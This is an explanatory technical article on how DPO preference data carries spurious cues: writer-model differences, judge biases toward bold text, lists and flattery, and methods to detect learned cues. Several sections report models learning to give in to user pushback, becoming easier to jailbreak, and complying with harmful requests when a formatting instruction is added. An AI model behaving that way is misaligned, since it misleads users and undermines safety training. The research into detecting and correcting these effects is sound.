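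Two datasets can have the same accuracy and still differ in how strongly training on them reinforces the cue. If independent writers put summaries in 70% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones, the accuracy is also 70%. But in 9% of those pairs only the rejected answer has a summary, and training on them weakens the model's preference for the cue. The reviser's dataset has no such pairs. In the log-linear theory of cue weights, a cue unrelated to any other feature gets a weight proportional to $(a-b)/(a+b)$, which is 1 for the reviser's pairs and 0.69 for the independent ones.

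The same ratio explains how a very rare cue can matter. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on pairs from UltraFeedback after deleting every pair with bold text. They then added pairs, equal to 0.7% of the data, in which the chosen answer had bold text and the rejected one was the same answer without it. By the formula, bold text predicts the choice in this mixture with about 50.4% accuracy, barely above chance. Yet the reward model scored the bold version of an answer higher 88% of the time, up from 57.5% without the extra pairs. Reward models are trained on pairs with the same kind of logistic loss as DPO, so a developer who checks for cues should also compute the accuracy on just the pairs where the cue differs.

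An average over the whole dataset can hide common cues too. Suppose headings appear in 60% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones for coding prompts, and the reverse for maths prompts. With equal numbers of each, using one rule to predict the chosen answer from headings is 50% accurate overall, but using opposite rules for the two subjects is 70% accurate. A model can tell the subject from the prompt, so it can learn both rules.

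### When one model writes every chosen answer

The gap between $p_w$ and $p_l$ is likely to be large when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, because every difference in how they write becomes a cue. Delta learning, a method that Geng and colleagues proposed and the Olmo 3 developers adopted, builds pairs this way, always choosing a larger model's answer over one from a smaller model of the same family.

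Curci and colleagues compared this method with a judged pool of models. They started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the answers and a language model ranked them. Keeping the prompts, they replaced all the answers with ones from a larger and a smaller model, and repeated this for five pairs of models. They trained OLMo 2 1B, fresh from SFT, on each version. The last column shows the change in its average score over four benchmarks, in percentage points:

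| Source of the answers | Pairs with a longer chosen answer | Median extra length of the chosen answer (characters) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |

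The five single pairs lowered the score by an average of 0.14 points, while the judged pool raised it by 4.80. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved when trained on the judged pool. When Curci and colleagues instead trained them with Qwen3 4B's answers chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's, three got worse and the other three improved less than they had with the pool.

Length can't be the main reason, because the OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length gap yet did worse than the Qwen3 pairs, and the loss divided each log-ratio by the answer's length. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at formatting in answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using eleven features, such as bold text, bullet points and a box around the final result. For one of the OLMo 2 pairs, the classifier's AUROC was 83%, meaning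 that it scored a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, selected as an extreme case, the AUROC was 100%.

This proves that the cues were available to learn, but not that DPO learned them or that they caused the poor scores. Such cues are also easy to find in school maths, since models often have a fixed way of marking the final answer. Curci and colleagues considered it impractical to remove every cue from such a varied dataset and retrain, so they tested their explanation indirectly by using more writers.

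They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, then one model from each, and marked the higher tier's answer chosen. The table shows average gains over seven benchmarks:

| Trained model | One pair of writers (average of five pairs) | Nine writers, no judge | Pool of models with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
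| Gemma-2-2B-IT | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

More writers helped three of the four models, but the judged pool was still well ahead. One reason may be that a writer's tier still often indicates whether its answer was chosen. Top-tier models write only chosen answers, bottom-tier models write only rejected ones, and every pair includes an answer from at least one of these two tiers. A model that could recognise the writers could still rank every pair correctly, although it would have to learn nine styles instead of two.

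In theory, having a judge choose from a pool of answers removes a cue completely only if the judge ignores the cue and the cue is unrelated to quality. If better models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict which answer is chosen, even if the judge ignores length.

### The evidence for delta learning

Geng and colleagues got much better results from single pairs of writer models. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had only been through SFT, to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average score over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which uses much stronger writers and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. With OLMo 2 7B, the single pair raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, and the OLMo 2 preference data raised it to 54.8.

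Model size also worked well as a substitute for a judge. GPT-4o picked the larger model's answer as better in 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead of size-based labels gave a slightly lower average of 62.9.

In this dataset, the smaller model's rejected answers were longer on average than the chosen ones (777 tokens versus 709), perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A model trained on these pairs could learn from this length cue to avoid endless repetition, which few developers would mind.

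Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models as writers, with sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the difference in quality until the difference reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the model worse than before DPO.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a much wider gap between the two writers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, averaged 83.2 on a set of reasoning benchmarks, and Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, averaged 35.1. DPO on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 72.9.

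Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested whether a wider gap helps a reasoning model, Nemotron-8B. All the training problems were in maths. A 3-billion-parameter model, s1-3B, wrote every rejected solution, and they varied the writer of the chosen solutions from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B. A stronger chosen writer made little difference to the trained model's maths scores but steadily improved its science and coding scores. Several of these pairs combined two model families, so style alone might well have been enough to tell the writers apart. But if the trained model had mostly learned style, it is hard to see why it would improve in subjects it hadn't trained on.

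In another experiment from the same paper, Lee and colleagues had a single model write all the solutions and built four datasets, one for each combination of right and wrong final answers in the chosen and rejected solutions. Training on any of the four raised the average maths score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen solutions were wrong and the rejected ones were right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But wrong solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so preferring them shouldn't have helped either. Something common to all four datasets, and unrelated to quality, may account for much of the gain.

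The evidence that reasoning quality matters is stronger when pairs are selected by it. A judge model rated each solution on five qualities, including whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in any one of these qualities worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and selecting by how well the steps followed from one another gave the most consistent results.

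Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues disagree most directly about OLMo 2. Both compared single pairs of writer models with OLMo 2 preference data, but one trained a 7B model and the other a 1B model, and they used different writers. Curci and colleagues didn't test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that had worked best for Geng and colleagues. Until someone trains both models on the same pairs, the results suggest that delta learning can match a judged pool but depends heavily on the choice of writers. A judged pool is the safer choice for a developer who can afford one, since it did about as well as delta learning in one set of experiments and much better in the other.

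### Traits that no single pair shows

The two writers can also differ in ways that a reader wouldn't notice in their answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then replied with one of eleven challenges, such as "Are you sure?" For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the share of answers that changed from right to wrong rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

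About half of the DPO data came from delta learning, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Most of the rest came from a pool of 23 models, with responses judged by GPT-4.1. Training on the delta learning half alone raised the rate to 35%, while training on the judged half alone had less than half the effect of the full dataset. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the delta learning half, the rate fell to 0.6%.

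The data contained no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of it was conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of those. The chosen answers didn't agree with users more often in general, either. A judge model found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time.

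The two writers did differ in how they respond to pressure, with Qwen3 32B giving in to the user 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers and found that the log of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

The logarithm comes from the DPO loss. The implicit reward depends on the ratio between the two writers' probabilities for an answer, as in Pan and colleagues' formula for the model that minimises that loss, so it is high for anything the chosen writer is more likely to write. A model that learns this reward on ordinary prompts may therefore become more like the chosen writer, and less like the rejected one, on other prompts too. The formula doesn't guarantee this wider effect, because it applies only to the kind of prompts in the data, but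 the results are consistent with it.

Capability could be part of the explanation. Larger models in these families tend to be both more capable and more likely to give in, so two models that differ widely in one usually differ widely in the other. Swapping the labels reverses both differences, so it can't separate their effects. The trained models also all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covers only multiple-choice questions.

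Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the pairs that seemed most responsible for the change, but deleting up to 60,000 of them did not lower the rate. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Consistent with this, 75,000 randomly selected delta learning pairs were enough to reach the rate produced by the full DPO stage.

An earlier result from Geng and colleagues may be another example of this. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and its average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data lowered the score only to 79.1. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 against 71.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this difference carried over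 to the model they trained.

Before using two models as writers, a developer should compare how they behave in general, not just read the answers they wrote for the dataset.

### What judges favour

Best-versus-worst sampling avoids these problems because one model writes both answers. A cue can then become more common in the chosen answers only through the judge's choices.

Researchers measure a judge's taste by showing it two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in one property. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues took answers with a particular kind of formatting or tone and made copies without it, 200 pairs for each kind. An unbiased judge would prefer each version about half the time. These are the shares in which three judges preferred the version with the property:

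| Property | GPT-4 Turbo | ArmoRM | Skywork-Critic 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| List | 76% | 51% | 89% |
| Emoji | 87% | 55% | 97% |
| Exclamation mark | 81% | 35% | 78% |
| Link | 87% | 27% | 75% |
| Affirmative tone | 89% | 29% | 85% |

ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer separately, which may be why it is close to neutral on lists and emojis, but it still scored answers with bold text higher almost every time. Xiao and colleagues used it as the judge in their experiments on how many answers to sample, and Huang and Goyal used it in theirs on choosing similar pairs. Some of the improvement in both sets of experiments could be due to bold text, since length-controlled win rates correct only for length.

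Newer judges vary widely. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five models on answers in Markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and the same content in plain prose. Another test paired concise answers with padded versions that were about 2.8 times as long. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or padded answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other:

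| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Padded over concise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting was the larger bias for every judge except Llama. In a third test, the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges preferred the longer answer at least 88% of the time, which shows that Claude and GPT-4o don't simply penalize length.

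The preference for Markdown might be reasonable if readers shared it. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Thirty pairs are too few to measure people's preferences precisely, but these two people chose Markdown much less often than the most biased judges did.

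#### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extended the comparison with people to five properties: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each property, they had GPT-4o write 100 pairs of answers in which one answer had much more of it than the other, and asked three people to judge every pair. They then gave the same pairs to four reward models and three language-model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

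The language models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. The reward models were close to people on flattery. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed from those of the majority of people in more than half of the pairs.

Lists were different because people, like the reward models, nearly always preferred them. The two disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. A developer who wants to please readers may therefore treat lists as part of the intended preference, at least for the short factual questions in this test.

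The pairs aren't perfectly controlled. In the paper's length example, the longer answer about exercise also has more detail and more technical language ("muscular fortification"), so a preference for either answer could have several causes.

A confident tone can sway judges too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) benchmarks twelve biases, including assertiveness, length and flattery, and reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are highly susceptible to several of them.

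#### How reward models pick up these tastes

Reward models get at least some of their biases from their own training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four of their reward models. When only one answer contained a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

A slight tilt of this kind can become a much stronger preference. Across the five properties, having more of the property correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices on the test pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's choices, so the reward model clearly favored properties that people, on the whole, slightly disliked.

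The way a developer asks for a judgment may also matter. Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting biases in UltraFeedback than in other data that GPT-4 had judged. They suggest this is because GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's answers for specific qualities, such as truthfulness, instead of picking the better one.

### From the judge's taste to the model's habits

A judge's preference for a feature becomes a cue only if the sampled answers differ in that feature. If two samples from a model differ in formatting half the time, and the judge picks the formatted answer in 65.5% of those cases, then choosing the formatted answer, and guessing at random when formatting doesn't differ, identifies the chosen answer in about 58% of all pairs. If the model formatted every answer, or none, the judge's preference for formatting would have no effect.

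Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on the trained model. They sampled five answers to each of 59,000 prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. They did this with four reward models, three of which they had deliberately biased towards bold text, lists or both. The original model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and all four trained models used even more, including the one whose reward model had learned only from pairs that contained neither. That reward model was almost neutral on lists, preferring them 51% of the time, so a developer can't assume that a nearly neutral judge will leave the model's formatting unchanged.

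Repeating the process made the bias stronger. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues split 60,000 prompts into three rounds and sampled each round's answers from the latest version of the model. After the first round of 20,000 prompts, the model used about as much bold text and as many lists as a model trained on all 60,000 at once, and it used more after further rounds. As the model uses more formatting, its new samples contain more of it for the judge to reward.

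Changes in length are harder to trace to a judge. When Geng and colleagues replaced their size-based labels with GPT-4o's, the trained model's answers became about 200 characters longer. They attributed this to GPT-4o's preference for long answers. But the size-based labels favoured the shorter answer on average, so switching to a judge that ignored length would probably also have made the model's answers longer.

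### Which method invites which cue

The likely cues follow from who wrote each side of the pair and who chose between them:

| How the developer makes the pairs | Cues from the writers | Cues from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Another model or a person corrects the answer | The reviser's stock phrases, added summaries and polish | None, unless a judge filters the corrections |
| The model corrects its own answer | Anything that the revision prompt encourages, such as warnings or emojis | None, unless a judge filters the corrections |
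| A model damages a good answer | Its typical errors, found only in rejected answers | None, unless a judge filters the pairs |
| A judge picks the best and worst of one model's samples | None, since both answers have the same writer | Length, bold text, lists, flattery or confidence, depending on the judge |
| A larger model's answer beats a smaller one's | Any difference in length, format or general behaviour | None |
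| A judge ranks answers from many models | Habits that the better models share | The same tastes as with one model's samples |

The first row may understate the risk when the reviser is a language model. If the developer asks it to make answers more engaging, it may well add the lists and bold text that it would favour as a judge. Blank and colleagues didn't test corrections, so it is also unclear whether a reviser's general behaviour, such as giving in to users, can pass through edits that keep most of the original text.

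Corrections can also introduce cues that sampling can't, because a reviser can add a phrase that the model would almost never have used. Best-versus-worst sampling mostly exaggerates the model's existing habits, since the judge can only choose among answers the model wrote.

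## How to tell whether a model has learned the cue

DPO training metrics can't show whether a model has learned the cue, because learning the cue can lower the loss as much as learning the intended preference. The developer has to examine the pairs before training, then test the trained model on answers that separate the cue from the core feature. The museum example, in which a reviser opens every correction with "To be precise", shows what the developer would find at each step.

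### Predicting the label from surface features

The test that takes the least compute doesn't require a DPO run. The developer lists surface features of the answers, such as length, bold text and the first few words. They then fit a logistic regression that uses the differences in these features between the two answers in a pair to predict which one was chosen. The developer doesn't give the classifier the prompt, and tests it on pairs that weren't used to fit it.

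The classifier would be right every time on the museum pairs, because the first three words reveal the label. The developer should then delete that phrase and run the test again. If half the documents contain the answer and half don't, accuracy falls to 50%, because the classifier can't tell which response fits a document it hasn't seen. If 90% of the documents lack the answer, the classifier can still reach 90% by always picking the response that admits ignorance. That score shows that the pairs include few cases where the document contains the answer.

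Real data can fail this test badly, as Curci and colleagues found when they trained a classifier on formatting alone.

If a classifier scores well at predicting the preferred answer from superficial features, the pairs contain a shortcut, but a model trained on them with DPO won't necessarily learn it. A predictive feature also isn't always a fault in the data, because better answers are sometimes longer for good reasons. Adding an independent quality score to the regression helps distinguish a fault from a real difference in quality. If length still predicts the choice between equally good answers, the labels depend on length itself. A low classifier score is weaker evidence, because the classifier can only use the features it is given and the pairs may contain other cues.

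### Searching for features nobody listed

Several methods from 2026 look for such features automatically. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses such a list as a few active features, to find 32 recurring differences, about four of which are active in any one pair. A language model names each difference from examples, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

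Across seven datasets, these features predicted the choices with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, Markdown formatting raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. Adding the prompt to the embeddings didn't improve the predictions. Movva and colleagues suspect this is because answers often reveal the question.

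The study left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. An embedding of a whole answer may also barely capture a three-word opening like "To be precise", so simple word counts are a better way to find it.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, combine sparse autoencoders with statistical tests to list the concepts that separate chosen from rejected answers. They applied this method to Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, and found that a model trained on it was easier to jailbreak than the SFT model it started from.

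They also planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the SFT prompts and 5% of the DPO pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B learned all of them. This is another case in which a rare feature had a large effect, although some of that effect may have come from the SFT data.

A search like this finds real qualities as well as cues, and someone has to separate them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies what predicts people's choices in fields such as humour, journalism and mathematics. The paper treats a feature as suspect if it reflects something outside the text, such as the time of day of a post, or if it stands in for another feature, as first-person writing might for a popular genre. It also uses a language model to check whether each feature is related to quality.

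They then estimate how much predictive value the search has missed, using a statistical method known from counts of unseen species:

$$\text{missed value} \;\le\; G\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} \;+\; \text{an allowance for rare, valuable features}$$

Here $G$ is the accuracy gained in the last round of searching and $\mu$ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added one percentage point and 20% of its proposals were new, the first term is 0.25 percentage points. The estimate needs the allowance because it assumes that the search finds the more valuable features first.

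### Cutting the answers short

Another check before training is to truncate both answers and see how many opening words are needed to predict the label. If the label is predictable from a few words, before either answer contains anything that could be right or wrong, it depends on how the answers open. In the museum pairs, the first three words are enough to predict the label.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained models on shortened answers from several datasets. The first four rows of the table show the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench, a test of how well they rank answers. The last row shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, which was 21.5% before training:

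| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, reward model | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback, reward model | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow, reward model | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (answers by people), reward model | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| Skywork, DPO | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 |

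Removing the second half of every answer did almost no harm to the reward model, and on RLHFlow it raised accuracy by six points. That gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Presumably, something in the second halves had been misleading the model. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, reward models trained on only the first tenth of each answer ranked 70.5% of test pairs correctly, compared with 88% for those trained on full answers.

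Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the early tokens. For DPO, those tokens have to include a good part of the answer, since the first third produced about 60% of the improvement and the first quarter produced none.

These results don't show that the early signal is a cue, because an answer that opens with the correct fact also reveals its quality early. Cutting both answers to the same fraction of their length keeps the longer one longer, so length can still reveal the label. A developer looking for cues should instead keep the same small number of words from the start of each answer, and read the openings that best predict the label.

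### Measuring the margin on pairs that differ only in the cue

After training, the developer can measure the cue's effect directly by adding the cue to an answer and changing nothing else. Moya and colleagues call the original and edited answers a tie, and the margin between them comes from the cue alone.

It helps to vary the core feature as well. For the question about Sunday hours, which the leaflet doesn't give, that makes four answers. The implicit rewards here are invented, with $\beta = 0.1$:

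| Answer | Without the phrase | With "To be precise" |
|---|---|---|
| The leaflet doesn't give Sunday hours | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| It closes at 4 pm | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The phrase raises the implicit reward by 0.8, while honesty raises it by only 0.3. This model has learned some honesty, but it gives a higher implicit reward to the answer with the phrase and an invented closing time than to the honest answer without the phrase.

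The implicit reward is a better measure here than the raw probability because it compares the model with the reference model, which removes the effect of how likely the phrase already was before DPO. It is also a sum over tokens, so the developer can see how much of it comes from the opening. Qi and colleagues compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model token by token and found that the two differed most at the start of an answer.

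How often the trained model writes the phrase depends on how often the reference model used it, as well as on the margin. A difference of 0.8 at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the version with the phrase by about 3,000. If the reference model used the phrase in one answer in a million, the trained model would use it in only about 0.3% of answers. If the reference model used it in 1% of answers, the trained model would use it in about 97%. The margin can therefore reveal a cue that a few hundred sampled answers would miss.

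### Making the cue point the wrong way

The next test is to give the cue to the worse answer and see which answer the model prefers. In the museum example, the worse answer would be "To be precise, it closes at 4 pm" and the better one "The leaflet doesn't give Sunday hours". The developer should report accuracy on such pairs separately from accuracy on pairs where the cue and the core feature agree, because a combined average would hide any difference.

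Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, ran this test with a cue in the prompt. In multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, they put "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. Every training label was correct. After SFT on these questions, three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters picked whichever option had the high reward, even when it was wrong, on 97–100% of questions. They still averaged 72–78% accuracy without the annotations, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

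A classifier that sees only the answers would have missed it too, because each answer is just a letter. To find a cue like this one, the developer has to check how the answer relates to the prompt.

For DPO, Jia and Wu trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 annotated questions, with the correct letter as the chosen answer and a random wrong letter as the rejected one. The trained models began to reason before answering, and the test allowed only eight tokens, so they never reached an answer. Jia and Wu instead read the scores that the model gave to each option letter as its next token. They counted how often the highest score went to a wrong option that they had marked with the high reward:

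| Training | With the misleading annotation | Without annotations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.0% | 6.0% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | 80.9% | 6.0% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 61.9% | 14.0% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 17.3% | 17.3% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, option A got the highest score on all 300 questions, and it happened to be the marked wrong option in 17.3% of them. The last row therefore contains no information about the cue and is not evidence that a high $\beta$ protects against cues.

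The result at $\beta = 0.1$ has a milder version of the same fault. Without annotations, A came first on about three-quarters of the questions. But when Jia and Wu looked only at questions where the marked option wasn't A, the model still followed the annotation 52–58% of the time, so most of the effect is real.

The difference between $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$ may not mean much either. Without annotations, the correct letter outscored the wrong one by an average of 14.9 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 2.0 at $\beta = 0.1$. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, so the model trained at 0.1 had probably learned less of everything, including the task. In the available training logs, both models ranked 100% of the training pairs correctly by the end, as did the model trained at $\beta = 0.5$.

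Letter scores also don't always match what a model writes. Jia and Wu trained another model with SFT on general instructions only, with no annotated questions. A scored highest almost every time, so the letter scores showed no sign of the cue, yet the model's written answers followed the misleading annotation on 59.7% of questions. The test therefore also needs a comparison model, because some models follow such annotations without having learned to from the data.

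The DPO experiment covers one model and single-letter answers. Jia and Wu didn't test whether longer answers produce the same dependence.

### Sampling answers on both sides of the boundary

The tests so far score answers that the developer wrote. The developer also needs to sample the model's own answers to questions on both sides of the preference boundary. In the museum example, these are questions about Saturday, which the leaflet covers, and Sunday, which it doesn't.

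A model that has learned always to admit ignorance will do well on Sunday and badly on Saturday. A model that has learned only the phrase will use it for both days and be no more accurate than before DPO. If the phrase appears everywhere but accuracy has improved on both days, the model has learned the intended preference along with a harmless habit. The developer can check whether the phrase still limited the improvement by deleting it from the pairs, training again and comparing the results.

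Overall accuracy is much less informative, as the results of Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, illustrate. They planted cues in 10% or 90% of the training data and compared SFT, DPO and KTO on three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some of their datasets added an irrelevant feature to the chosen answers, such as a date. Others restricted the data to a narrow range, for example by making every chosen answer "no answer". These are average accuracies on ordinary questions, with the 10% result first and the 90% result second:

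| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, chosen answers contain certain common words | 55.1 / 56.7 | 77.5 / 78.1 | 80.2 / 80.7 |
| Maths, correct results are all between 1 and 5 | 53.8 / 64.3 | 78.7 / 77.9 | 80.0 / 75.1 |
| Questions about a document, chosen answers contain a date | 39.9 / 42.3 | 31.1 / 30.2 | 30.4 / 31.7 |
| Questions about a document, chosen answers are "no answer" | 46.5 / 10.8 | 30.9 / 28.4 | 30.7 / 20.0 |

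Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in maths, while SFT is better for questions about documents. In the last row, which is the closest to the museum example, SFT's score collapsed while DPO's fell by only 2.5 points.

DPO may look good here only because it changed the models very little. Its accuracy on document questions stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the pattern. The DPO runs also made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, while SFT made three passes at nearly seven times that rate. Scores for the untrained models would show whether DPO had changed them much, but the published results table doesn't include those scores.

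Steady accuracy also doesn't show that a model ignored the cue, because it could answer just as many questions correctly while adding a pointless date to every answer. Shuieh and colleagues would have had to count the dates, or attach them to wrong answers, to find out whether the model had learned the cue.

### Looking for changes nobody predicted

All of these tests after training start from a suspected cue. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, looked for unexpected changes by comparing the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model before and after DPO. The method has four steps:

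1. Give both versions the same prompt. Feed each answer through the version from before DPO, average its internal activations, and subtract the old answer's average from the new one's. The result is a vector that represents the change in behaviour.
2. Do the same for each preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the chosen one's.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between every change in behaviour and every pair.
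4. Group similar prompts and pairs together, then read the groups.

Some groups showed familiar changes in style, with the model now bolding section titles and replying at greater length to short greetings. Another group pointed to a safety failure, in which the model sometimes complied with harmful requests after DPO. In the pattern that Xiao and Aranguri went on to study, it complied when a request included a harmless formatting instruction but refused the same request without one, so standard safety tests could easily miss the failure. On 120 harmful requests with such an instruction, 7.6% of its answers were harmful, compared with almost none before DPO.

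Goodfire, the company Aranguri works for, published its own account of the study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which is more cautious about the grouping step. The group that contained this failure also contained compliance with other harmful requests, and Goodfire doesn't claim that grouping alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions. A person also has to read the groups and decide which ones matter.

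To trace the failure, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the change vectors from 150 prompts that triggered it and ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by their similarity to that average. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. They then removed the top 30,000 pairs or reversed their labels, and repeated the DPO stage. The table shows the share of harmful answers, along with the results for other ways of ranking the pairs:

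| How they ranked the pairs | 30,000 pairs removed | 30,000 labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Similarity of gradients | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Toxicity, rated by a language model | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Similarity of activations | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the pairs cut the failure by 63% and reversing their labels cut it by 78%. This is strong evidence that the pairs were responsible, because Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and retrained the model instead of relying on a correlation. But reversing 30,000 random labels also cut the failure by about a third, so the 78% isn't all due to correcting mistakes.

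Ranking by activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language model, but it was less accurate for small interventions. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, harmful answers fell to 5.1% with the activation ranking and 3.5% with the language model's.

### Telling wrong labels from cues

The OLMo 2 failure came from wrong labels rather than a superficial cue, whereas every label in the museum pairs is right. The pairs behind that failure rewarded compliance itself, because the chosen answer was the compliant one that the developers should have wanted to reject.

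To tell a superficial cue from a wrong label, the developer can remove the suspicious feature from both answers, or add it to both, and have a careful judge compare them again. If the chosen answer still wins, the feature is a cue. If it loses, the label is probably wrong. When the feature is the behaviour itself, as with a refusal, removing it would change the answer's meaning, so the judge has to decide whether that behaviour was right for the prompt.

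The distinction matters because reversing labels only helps when they are wrong. Reversing the museum pairs would teach the model to invent closing times.

Wrong labels can follow a pattern that a model learns. According to Goodfire, the highest-ranked pairs often had prompts with detailed instructions about tone and format. That may be why the failure appeared only with a formatting instruction. GPT-4o graded the answers and may have given credit for following those instructions, which a refusal can't follow.

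Human voters can produce the same kind of label. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate on LMArena by 31 percentage points. Relabelling the harmful examples raised the safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance.

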